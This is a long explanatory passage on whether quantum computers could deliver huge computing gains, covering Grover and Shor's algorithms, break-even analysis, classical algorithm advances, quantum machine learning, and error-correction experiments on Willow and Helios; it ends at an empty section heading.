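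AI's share of the world's electricity has also grown since Forethought put it at 0.1% to 0.3%, which leaves less room to add chips. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 probably drew a combined average of 12 to 16 gigawatts, or 0.35% to 0.47% of the world's electricity, and in September Epoch's list covered only 44% of the world's AI computing power. The true share is probably close to 1%, so it could grow 10- to 30-fold before reaching Forethought's ceiling of 10% to 30%.

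The 3,000-fold increase in energy would be even harder to achieve. If people's total energy use, now about 20 terawatts, grew that much, it would reach 60,000 terawatts, a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Today's solar panels couldn't collect that much even if they covered every continent and ocean.

If 64-bit machines became 6 orders of magnitude more efficient, a computer a trillion times as powerful as today's would draw 42 terawatts, about twice humanity's current total energy use. If they gained 4.5 orders of magnitude, it would draw 1,300 terawatts, about 65 times current use. Generating either amount on Earth is physically possible, but even the smaller one would require an energy industry several times the size of today's, with most of its output going to a single computer.

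## What would a quantum computer do faster?

To match the three yardsticks, a quantum computer would have to need fewer steps than an ordinary, or "classical", computer. Its hardware is unlikely to develop faster basic operations than ordinary chips, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Quantum Initiative. The quantum speedup is the factor by which the number of steps falls when a quantum algorithm replaces the best classical one. This factor is astronomically large for a few problems, but for many others there is no speedup.

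### Why trying every answer at once doesn't help

Suppose a computer has to find the one key out of N that opens a file. A quantum computer can put its qubits into an equal combination of all N keys and run the checking program once on the whole combination. But a measurement gives a single key at random. Each key has an amplitude of 1/√N, so the chance of getting the right key is 1/N. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, point out that a classical computer has the same chance if it tests one random key.

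To do better, the machine has to change the amplitudes before anyone measures them. In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs found a way to do this by repeating two operations.

The first step flips the sign of the right key's amplitude. The checking program can do this even though nobody knows which key is right. The program flips an answer bit when a key works. If the answer bit starts in the combination (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, flipping it gives (|1⟩ − |0⟩)/√2, which is the same state with a minus sign. Only the right key triggers the flip, so only its amplitude changes sign.

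The second operation replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. It treats every key alike, so it needs no knowledge of the answer either. With four items, of which the third is right, one round goes like this:

| Stage | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the sign flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
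| After replacing a with 2m − a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The wrong items' amplitudes have canceled, so a measurement now gives item 3 with certainty after a single run of the checking program. A classical computer would need up to three runs, and 2.25 on average. A second quantum round would bring the chance of measuring item 3 back to 1/4.

Larger searches take more rounds. The first round roughly triples the right item's amplitude, from 1/√N to 3/√N, and each of the next few rounds adds about 2/√N more. The amplitude gets close to 1 after about 0.79√N rounds. For a million items that is 785 rounds, while a classical computer would need 500,000 tests on average. This is a quadratic speedup, in which M quantum steps replace roughly M² classical ones.

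The amplitudes of two paths through a computation can cancel only if both paths end in exactly the same state, including any leftover bits. A quantum program therefore has to reset those bits without erasing information, which it does with Charles Bennett's method from reversible computing.

### Why search can't go any faster

Bennett and his colleagues also proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's if it can learn about the items only by testing them.

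The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm. In one, no item is right, and in the other, item y is. The runs differ only in what happens when the machine tests y, so the effect depends on how much amplitude the machine gives to y. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1 in each test and therefore to T over T tests. With N items to share this total, at least one item gets T/N or less. If that item is y, its amplitudes over the T tests add up to at most T/√N (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Each test can push the two runs apart by at most twice y's amplitude, so the final distance between them is at most

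2T/√N.

Two fully distinguishable quantum states are √2 apart. The machine therefore needs at least 0.71√N tests to tell the runs apart with certainty, and Grover's algorithm uses 0.79√N.

For breaking codes, this means that a quantum computer can search for keys twice as long in the same number of steps. For a 100-bit key, that is a gain of 100 bits, compared with 40 from a trillionfold increase in classical computing power. But the quantum steps are slow. Finding a 128-bit key takes 1.4 × 10^19 rounds, which would take 4.6 million years at 100,000 rounds a second. Adding machines helps less than it would in a classical search. Each of P machines needs about √(N/P) rounds to search N keys, so a million quantum computers would be only a thousand times as fast as one.

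The proof doesn't cover searches in which the computer can exploit some pattern in the problem. Bennett and colleagues stress that they ruled out only a "black-box" method, one that makes no use of how the checking program works.

### Factoring

The most famous quantum algorithm, which Peter Shor introduced in 1994, exploits a pattern that would let a quantum computer quickly find the prime factors of a large number and solve a related problem, discrete logarithms. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on these problems being hard to solve.

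Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of another number, such as 7, by 15. The remainders of 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. When the number to be factored is larger, these neighbors usually share a factor with it instead of being factors themselves, and a classical computer can easily extract the shared factor.

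The hard part is finding the period, which for a 2,048-bit number can have about 600 digits. The quantum computer takes an equal combination of a huge range of powers and computes all their remainders. Measuring the remainder leaves a combination of only the powers that produce that result, which are spaced one period apart. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes their amplitudes interfere, much as light does after passing through evenly spaced slits. The amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the period.

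The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the number of bits in the number being factored. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes it about eight times slower, while the number field sieve, the standard classical method, becomes nearly a trillion times slower. People usually call this an exponential speedup, though the sieve's running time grows slightly more slowly than a true exponential.

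NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 2^112 steps on a classical computer. At one step per operation, LineShine would need 75 million years, and a machine a trillion times faster would need 40 minutes. A quantum computer needs a few billion steps, which would take less than a day at 100,000 steps a second.

Nobody has proved that classical computers can't factor quickly. Bennett and colleagues explain that such proofs are difficult because showing that quantum computers can efficiently solve something classical ones can't would also settle a major open question, whether some problems need little memory but a great deal of time. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) treats the long failure to find a fast classical method as strong evidence that the advantage is real. *Quantum Computation Beyond the Circuit Model* (2008) notes that no quantum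 speedup can be more than exponential, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one by tracking all of its amplitudes.

### Simulating molecules and materials

The other main use is simulating quantum systems, which the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1982, according to the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019). The memory a classical computer needs to simulate a quantum system exactly often grows exponentially with the size of the system. Storing the amplitudes for 50 two-state particles, at 16 bytes per amplitude, takes 18 petabytes, and every extra particle doubles that. A trillion times as much memory would allow only about 40 more particles.

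A quantum computer needs just one qubit for each of these particles. It copies their behavior in many short steps. If A and B stand for two sets of forces on the particles, their combined effect over a time t is approximately

e^(−i(A+B)t) ≈ (e^(−iAt/r) × e^(−iBt/r))^r.

The computer applies A alone for time t/r, then B alone for the same time, and repeats this r times. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/r. For particles with ordinary short-range forces, the number of operations grows as a modest power of the number of particles instead of exponentially.

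Some problems about quantum systems are probably hard even for quantum computers. One is finding a system's lowest-energy state, which is what chemists most often want to know. *The vast world of quantum advantage* describes a result showing that quantum computers can efficiently do an easier task, cooling a system until no small change lowers its energy further. Classical computers can't do this efficiently unless they can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

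Chemists rarely need an exact simulation, however, and classical approximations work well for many molecules. A quantum computer's practical speedup for a particular molecule may therefore be far smaller than its exponential speedup over exact classical methods.

### Most computing

A quantum computer could run a spreadsheet or a web browser, but very slowly. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates that a hypothetical machine with 10,000 logical qubits, doing a basic operation on all of them every ten microseconds, would perform about 10,500 16-bit operations a second. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 195 trillion by the paper's count.

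For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that no quantum algorithm would help much. Suppose a computer must determine whether a list of n hidden bits contains an odd number of ones. If a quantum algorithm reads bits T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T. A polynomial whose answer changes whenever any single bit changes must have degree at least n. So T is at least n/2, and a quantum computer can at best halve the number of reads.

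A proof from November 2026 rules out large speedups for many more problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, depends noticeably on at least one bit. A classical computer can then read that bit, find the next important one, and repeat this until it knows the answer. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an internal model of Anthropic's Claude. So quantum computers can't have an exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random bits if they learn about the bits only by reading them.

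The theorem doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm, whose remainders follow a pattern, or to simulation. It also doesn't cover problems that require finding a solution rather than answering yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a problem of this kind that a quantum computer could solve exponentially faster, even on random data.

| Problem | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Speedup |
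|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring an n-bit number | Nearly exponential in n, by the best known method | About n³ | Exponential, loosely speaking |
| Exactly simulating n quantum particles | Exponential in n | A modest power of n | Exponential |
| Finding one of N items by testing | N/2 on average | 0.79√N | Quadratic |
| Checking whether n bits have an odd number of ones | n | n/2 | Twofold |
| Most everyday programs | T | T or more | None |

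### When a speedup pays off

A smaller number of steps saves time only if it outweighs the slowness of each step. Suppose a classical machine does 10^18 steps a second, about half LineShine's speed, and a quantum computer does 10^5, since it has to correct errors all the time. If M quantum steps replace M^d classical ones, the two machines take equally long when

M/10^5 = M^d/10^18, or M = (10^13)^(1/(d − 1)).

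For a quadratic speedup, d is 2, so M is 10^13 and the quantum computer has to run for 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, to break even. For a quartic speedup, d is 4, so M is about 21,500 and the quantum computer breaks even after 0.2 seconds.

The quantum computer's lead grows on larger problems, which take longer to run. The table shows how long a job has to run for the quantum computer to match the classical machine, and to match machines a thousand, a million and a trillion times as fast.

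| Speedup | Breaks even | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3.2 years | 3,200 years | 3.2 million years | 3.2 trillion years |
| Cubic | 32 seconds | 17 minutes | 9 hours | 1 year |
| Quartic | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | 22 seconds | 36 minutes |

All the times in the table assume that testing one candidate takes a single step. If it takes a thousand steps on both machines, all the times become a thousand times longer.

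Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, used the same formula with estimates for real hardware. They put one reliable logic operation on superconducting qubits at 170 microseconds. If a test takes only 100 operations, a quadratic speedup breaks even after 2.4 hours against a single classical core, but after about a year against 3,000 cores. (Error correction alone would probably keep thousands of cores busy.)

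The paper's more realistic example is simulated annealing, which searches for a good solution by making random changes and applying a steadily stricter test for which ones to keep. With 512 variables, one step takes 0.44 seconds on the quantum computer and 7 billionths of a second on a classical core. Against a million classical cores, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would have to run for 880,000 years to break even. With a quartic speedup it would break even after 4.9 hours, but nobody expects a quartic speedup for this problem.

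Hoefler and colleagues calculated how complicated each test could be if the quantum computer had to overtake a single classical chip within about two weeks. A test could contain 0.2 multiplications of 16-bit numbers with a quadratic speedup, 45,800 with a cubic speedup and 2.8 million with a quartic one. They ruled out useful gains from current quantum algorithms "in the foreseeable future" for weather simulation, for turbulent flow and for finding drugs with Grover's algorithm.

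Later estimates haven't changed this much. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), on pricing the risk that a trading partner defaults, used better circuits and got a less pessimistic figure, but it still advises seeking speedups greater than quadratic or greatly improving error correction. The *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects broad practical advantage in chemistry, materials, code-breaking and optimization to take between 10^9 and 10^12 operations. At 10^5 operations a second, that is between three hours and four months. Optimization doesn't seem to belong on this list if its speedup is only quadratic, because 10^12 quantum steps would then replace 10^24 classical ones. The quantum computer would take 116 days, and the classical machine, at 10^18 operations a second, would take 12.

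Quadratic speedups have a better chance of becoming useful over a century. If the classical machine does c steps a second and the quantum one q, a quadratic speedup breaks even after c/q² seconds. Making the quantum computer 100 times faster would cut the break-even time from 3.2 years to 2.8 hours. If the classical machine also became 1,000 times faster, that time would rise to 116 days. So quadratic speedups become more useful as long as quantum speed grows faster than the square root of classical speed. Babbush and colleagues thought a hundredfold increase in the rate of the slowest logic operations might be possible with many more qubits, but a thousandfold one would probably need a breakthrough.

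A quadratic speedup would also be far more useful for a problem that classical computers can't split up. Against one core doing 2 billion steps a second, the quantum computer would break even in 0.2 seconds. But most problems with known quadratic speedups involve searching or random sampling, which are among the easiest to divide between cores.

### Better classical algorithms

The comparison also changes when someone finds a better classical method. A quantum experiment on a two-dimensional model of a magnet beat brute-force classical simulation, but researchers then reproduced its results on classical computers by making better use of the problem's structure, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that in other experiments quantum computers have already beaten classical ones at artificial tasks, though less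 than half of the research community seems to agree. None of those tasks has a use beyond showing the advantage.

The biggest surprise about classical algorithms came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI models to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that involves deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Under the hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on since 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

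Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method without human help, and that the algorithm even counts the solutions. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the algorithm beats every method whose running time is exponential in n. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

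2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

times a power of the problem's size. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a simpler proof, just 18 pages long.

Even before October, the best classical algorithm for 3-SAT was faster than a plain Grover search. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2), or 1.41^n, quantum steps to search all 2^n combinations, while the classical algorithm took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is roughly 10^15 steps for Grover's algorithm and 4 × 10^11 for the classical one. A quantum computer could do better by applying Grover's idea to the random choices inside the classical algorithm, which would reduce the total to about 1.143^n steps, or 650,000 for 100 variables.

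For large enough n, the new classical algorithms are faster than even this combination. Bennett and colleagues proved that a quantum computer that only tests candidates cannot reach such speeds, but the new algorithms can because they work with the conditions themselves. Quantum researchers may find ways to speed up the new method too.

The result makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The programs engineers use for such problems, such as checking chip designs, can often handle millions of variables by learning from dead ends. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he expects no version of the new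 algorithm will ever beat these programs.

The theoretical gain doesn't extend to every hard problem either. Translating the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the advantage disappears, and the best classical algorithm for the original problem still takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities. But the refutation is a reason for caution about factoring, whose difficulty many experts also assume but nobody has proved.

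### Training and running AI models

Quantum computers are bad at doing large amounts of simple arithmetic and at handling large amounts of data, and AI models require both. A quantum computer doing 10,500 operations a second would take almost 3 quadrillion years to do the 9.4 × 10^26 operations that went into training GPT-6 Astra. Even if a quadratic speedup applied to the whole calculation, which no known algorithm achieves, it would take about 90 years.

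Proposals for quantum machine learning therefore try to avoid ordinary arithmetic. Many build on an algorithm for solving systems of linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It stores N numbers as the amplitudes of log₂ N qubits, so 20 qubits can hold the solution for a million unknowns. For suitable equations, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of N instead of with N, which is an exponential speedup.

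But loading a million arbitrary numbers into the machine takes about a million steps, which is enough to cancel the speedup. Getting the full solution out is just as hard, because measuring 20 qubits gives only 20 bits and destroys the rest of the information. The algorithm helps only if a short formula can generate the equations and the user wants a small fact about the solution, such as an average.

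Hoefler and colleagues put the loading speed of their hypothetical quantum computer at a billion bits a second, 10,000 times slower than a single classical chip. A language model with 500 billion 4-bit weights holds 2 × 10^12 bits, so the quantum computer would take 33 minutes to load them once, and it would usually have to load them again after each measurement. Nvidia's GB300 can read all the weights in 0.03 seconds.

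Classical algorithms have also caught up with some of the claimed speedups. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It assumed that the customers' ratings were already in a data structure that let the quantum computer quickly prepare the right amplitudes. In 2018 Ewin Tang noticed that the same structure lets a classical computer quickly pick out the ratings that matter most. A small sample of the ratings is enough to make good recommendations, because people's tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns.

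The number of steps in Tang's classical algorithm also grew only as a power of the logarithm of the number of customers and products. The quantum algorithm was therefore no longer exponentially faster, though it might still be faster by a smaller factor. Researchers soon used the same idea to show that quantum algorithms for grouping similar data and for finding the main patterns in it were not exponentially faster either. The idea works when a few patterns explain most of the data, which is common in machine learning.

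Quantum machine learning looks more promising when the data comes from a quantum system, such as a molecule the computer is already simulating, because the data then doesn't need to be loaded. A quantum computer could also help AI indirectly, by calculating molecular properties that classical methods get wrong and adding them to an ordinary model's training data. Both uses would depend on the speedup for simulation, and neither would make training a language model faster.

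## Can a large quantum computer be built?

Shor's algorithm needs a few billion steps to factor a 2,048-bit number, and even on good physical qubits, about one operation in a thousand fails. At that rate, a program of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and a program of 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. A useful quantum computer therefore has to correct errors while it runs, and most of its qubits will be used only for that.

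### Why qubits fail

A qubit's state changes when anything outside the computer's control disturbs it, such as heat, a stray field or a neighboring qubit. The pulses that carry out operations are also never exact. In Willow, a Google chip with 105 superconducting qubits, a qubit left in state 1 decays to 0 after 68 millionths of a second on average, according to Google Quantum AI's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024).

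A bit flip swaps 0 and 1. A phase flip turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. This doesn't change the chance of measuring 0 or 1, but quantum algorithms work by making amplitudes cancel, and a wrong sign makes the wrong ones cancel. Qubits can also "leak" into a third state that is neither 0 nor 1.

### A three-qubit code

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking the majority value. A quantum computer can't do the same, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and because measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

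The three-qubit code gets around both problems. It spreads α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ over three qubits as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. No single qubit holds α and β by itself, so these aren't three copies. The computer uses extra qubits to measure whether qubits 1 and 2 match, and whether 2 and 3 match, without measuring the value of any of the three.

| Flipped qubit | The two parts of the state | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
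|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 and 111 | Same | Same |
| 1 | 100 and 011 | Different | Same |
| 2 | 010 and 101 | Different | Different |
| 3 | 001 and 110 | Same | Different |

In every row, both parts of the state give the same check results. The checks therefore show which qubit flipped without giving any information about α and β, and the computer can flip that qubit back.

The code also handles partial errors, because the checks turn an error of any size into either no error or a whole flip, which the code can fix. Suppose a bad pulse gives the flipped state an amplitude of 0.1. When the computer runs the checks, there is a 99% chance that the state returns to normal and a 1% chance that the flip becomes complete, in which case the checks show where it is.

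The code fails if two or three qubits flip, because the majority is then wrong. If each flips independently with probability p, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When p is 1%, the code fails 0.03% of the time, 34 times less often than a single qubit. But it doesn't correct phase flips. A phase flip on any of the three qubits changes the sign of β, so phase errors become three times as likely. Practical codes have to catch both kinds of error and work even though the checks themselves sometimes go wrong.

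### The threshold theorem

Adding qubits also adds places where errors can occur. But in the late 1990s, several groups proved the threshold theorem, which states that adding qubits removes errors faster than it creates them if the physical error rate is below a certain value and errors in different places aren't too strongly correlated. The error rate of the protected qubit, called the logical error rate, then falls exponentially and can become as low as the user needs.

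The best-studied design is the surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid and checks small groups of neighbors. Its size is its "distance", d. A code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical qubit and can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors at once. The logical error rate per round of checks is roughly

0.1 × (p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold, which is around 1%.

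A recent design for factoring a 2,048-bit number runs 1,399 logical qubits for about five days, at a million rounds a second. That gives 6 × 10^14 chances for a logical error, so the logical error rate has to be about 10^-15 per qubit per round. If the physical error rate p is 0.1%, each increase of two in the code distance cuts the logical error rate tenfold, and the required distance is 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one. If p is 0.5%, the required distance is 93, or about 17,000 physical qubits for each logical one. If p is 2%, adding qubits raises the logical error rate.

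*Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a similar quick estimate for an older version of the algorithm. It multiplies 4,096 logical qubits by 729 physical qubits each to get about 3 million physical qubits. Since 729 is 27², the estimate apparently leaves out the qubits that check for errors, which would nearly double the total.

### Storing a logical qubit

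Google was the first to show clearly that a surface code could work below the threshold. On its Willow chip, it built a distance-7 code with 49 qubits for the data, 48 for the checks and 4 more to remove leakage. The logical error rate was 0.143% per round, and it fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit.

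In October 2026 Quantinuum did much better with Helios, which uses barium ions held in electric fields as its qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds in each run. It failed in 178 of 15,840 runs with 13 physical qubits, 17 of 21,600 with 37, and 3 of 29,000 with 73. The last result is about five failures per million rounds, although with only three failures the true rate could easily be anywhere from three to nine per million. The previous record, also on Helios, was 46 per million, according to Quantum Computing Report.

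| | Willow | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits in the largest code | 101 | 73 |
| Logical errors per round | 0.143% | 0.0005% |
| Reduction for each increase of two in distance | 2.14-fold | 12-fold |
| Time per round | 1.1 microseconds | A few milliseconds |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit for an error rate of 10^-15 | 13,000 | 940 |

In the last row, each further increase in distance is assumed to cut errors by the same factor. Helios would then need far fewer qubits than Willow, but its rounds take thousands of times longer.

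Google also found a reason to doubt such extrapolations. It ran larger versions of the three-qubit code, which need fewer qubits than a surface code, for 20 billion rounds. Errors stopped falling at about 10^-10 per round, which is 100,000 times too high for factoring. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighboring qubits at once, and Google didn't know why. If the rate of bursts grows in proportion to the number of qubits, a million-qubit computer would have one about every quarter of a second. Engineers may well solve this too. An earlier Google chip had bursts every ten seconds, and a change to its superconducting junctions stopped them.

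### Computing with logical qubits

The Helios record comes from an experiment that only stored a qubit, although Quantinuum's chief executive describes it in Stevens (2026), *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center*, as "up to a million operations with five errors". Lavasani and colleagues separately tested operations on pairs of logical qubits and found about 70 errors per million. These tests used the distance-5 code; Helios has too few qubits for two distance-7 codes.

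Those were also the easy operations. In many codes, the computer can carry out Clifford gates by acting on each physical qubit separately, so that one fault can't spread within a code. But classical computers can efficiently simulate any program made only of Clifford gates, so useful algorithms also need a harder operation, such as the T gate. To perform one, the computer usually has to prepare a special state and test it, starting again if the test fails.

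In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026), Perlin, He and colleagues at JPMorganChase and Quantinuum ran two complete small programs with T gates. They used a code that has seven physical qubits per logical qubit and can correct any single error. One program looks for good solutions to optimization problems, and the other solves linear equations. With up to eight logical qubits and nine T gates, the optimization program did about as well as the same program without error correction. The largest run used 12 logical qubits on 97 physical ones and still beat random guessing.

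Each logical T gate failed about 0.27% of the time, but factoring needs billions of such gates. The team also didn't make the whole computation fault tolerant. Each building block kept a single fault from becoming uncorrectable, but the computer didn't correct errors often enough between blocks to rule out faults combining across blocks.

A long computation also requires interpreting the checks while it is running, because later steps depend on earlier results. Lavasani and colleagues interpreted theirs afterwards. On December 2, Quantinuum reported a small logical computation in which an Nvidia processor interpreted the checks in time for seven decisions during the run (Rehman 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). In a separate test, interpreting the checks this way cut the error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations.

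### The 70-qubit calculation

Counts of logical qubits can be misleading because they don't show how well the qubits are protected against errors. Helios has run 94 logical qubits with codes that only detect errors and 48 with codes that can correct them, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum Researchers Demonstrate Quantum Computations With Dozens of Protected Logical Qubits*. These codes use so few physical qubits for each logical one that the protection is weak.

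The same problem affects a widely reported calculation by IBM and the University of Chicago. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) says that it used 70 error-corrected qubits and that classical computers couldn't match it. But the paper behind it, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes error detection, in which the computer discards every run that fails a check. The calculation in the paper's current version used 64 data qubits and 12 check qubits, and the computer kept only about one run in 2,600. If a program twice as large had twice as many chances to fail a check, the computer would keep about one run in 7 million. Martiel and colleagues accept that the method can't scale indefinitely.

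Classical computers have also caught up. Other researchers soon reproduced the original 70-qubit calculation, so IBM and Chicago changed the layout. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then did the new 64-qubit task on eight Nvidia chips in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. The classical samples were also more accurate, with a fidelity (closeness to the ideal quantum state) of at least 0.908, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.349 for the quantum computer.

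The error checks made the program easier to simulate. The designers could put T gates only where the checks wouldn't detect them, and good checks leave few such places early in the program. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and late T gates take little computing to simulate.

### How many qubits would break a key?

Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit number have fallen greatly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time was about a hundredth as large for their design as for comparable earlier ones. Their version of the algorithm uses about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, which are as hard to protect as T gates.

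In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) reduced the number of qubits needed to below a million, with the same assumptions about the hardware. The biggest change was in the arithmetic. To multiply 17 by 4, for example, one can keep only the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. The number 17 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3, and the number 4 leaves 1, 4 and 4. Multiplying these in pairs and taking remainders again gives 2, 3 and 5, and 68 is the only number below 105 with those remainders. Gidney's design does this with thousands of primes, each about 22 bits long, so the computer never has to hold a 2,048-bit number. It also keeps only the leading digits of the result.

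Three other researchers had found this method in 2024, but their version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney cut the number more than a hundredfold. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly and used less space to prepare the special states for the hard gates.

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) speeds up Gidney's approach on the same kind of hardware. Most of the other recent reductions depend on better hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that fit many logical qubits into one block, but their checks need connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on superconducting circuits in which bit flips are so rare that the code mainly corrects phase flips. Its qubit count assumes no bit flips at all and roughly doubles in a less favorable case.

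| Design | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Flat grid, 0.1% errors | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Flat grid, 0.1% errors | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | Flat grid, 0.1% errors | 1 million | 2.7 days |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Long-range connections, 0.1% errors | Under 100,000 | A month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Ions, 0.01% errors, 1-millisecond rounds | 1 million | Under three months |
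| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | Cat qubits, no bit flips | 23,000 | 3.1 days |

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower estimate for code-breaking in general, using atoms that lasers can move. A machine with fewer qubits isn't necessarily easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), which is about a different kind of key, argues that a machine with half a million qubits in a flat grid is better understood, and probably more feasible, than one with under 100,000 qubits and Pinnacle's connections.

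A million qubits is about 10,000 times as many as Willow has, or 13 doublings. Atoms may be easier to scale up. Researchers have trapped more than 6,000 in one array, although they have computed with only hundreds.

### Kalai's correlated errors

Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, has argued for two decades that large quantum computers are impossible. One of his arguments, made in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), is that small, noisy quantum computers can do only very simple computations. He argued that they therefore could not beat a classical computer or achieve good error correction, which is harder.

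Later that year, Google said that its 53-qubit chip had done in 200 seconds what would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Kalai's *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020) admits that this challenged his argument. Classical methods have since outperformed that chip on the same task, so this part of his prediction has held up better than it first seemed to. The part about error correction has held up poorly, because the logical qubits on Willow and Helios improved with size, as error-correction theory predicts.

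His other argument concerns the threshold theorem's assumption that errors are only weakly correlated. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) restates his 2006 conjecture about entangled qubits, whose states can't be described separately. Suppose a computer entangles qubits 1 and 3 indirectly, by linking each of them to qubit 2. If each link scrambles its two qubits with probability t, standard models imply that 1 and 3 are scrambled together with probability t², because both links have to fail. At t = 0.5%, that is 1 in 40,000. Kalai conjectures that this is physically impossible and that the true probability is close to t.

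Error correction entangles most of the qubits in a code, so errors would then come in large groups. Kalai considers a case in which, for every pair of qubits, the chance that at least one fails is t, and it is equally likely that only the first fails, only the second fails or both do. In a large machine, the chance that at least a fraction s of all the qubits fail together (for s below one half) is then at least about

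t × (1 − 2s)/(3(1 − s)).

For a quarter of the qubits, this is 0.22t however large the machine is. Adding qubits wouldn't help.

The Helios data allow a rough test. If t were 0.1%, a quarter of the qubits would fail together about once in 4,500 rounds. The 73-qubit code ran for about 590,000 rounds, so this would have happened about 130 times. The stored value would have come out wrong in about half of those cases, giving roughly 65 failures, but there were only three. That is strong evidence against this simple version of the conjecture, though Kalai doesn't commit to an exact value of t or to this exact pattern.

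Google's hourly bursts show that correlated errors exist, but they are far rarer than Kalai's conjecture requires. He proposes a more direct experiment that would entangle two qubits through a third and measure whether their joint error is closer to t or t². It needs only a few qubits, so existing machines could run it.

### Control, and quantum mechanics itself

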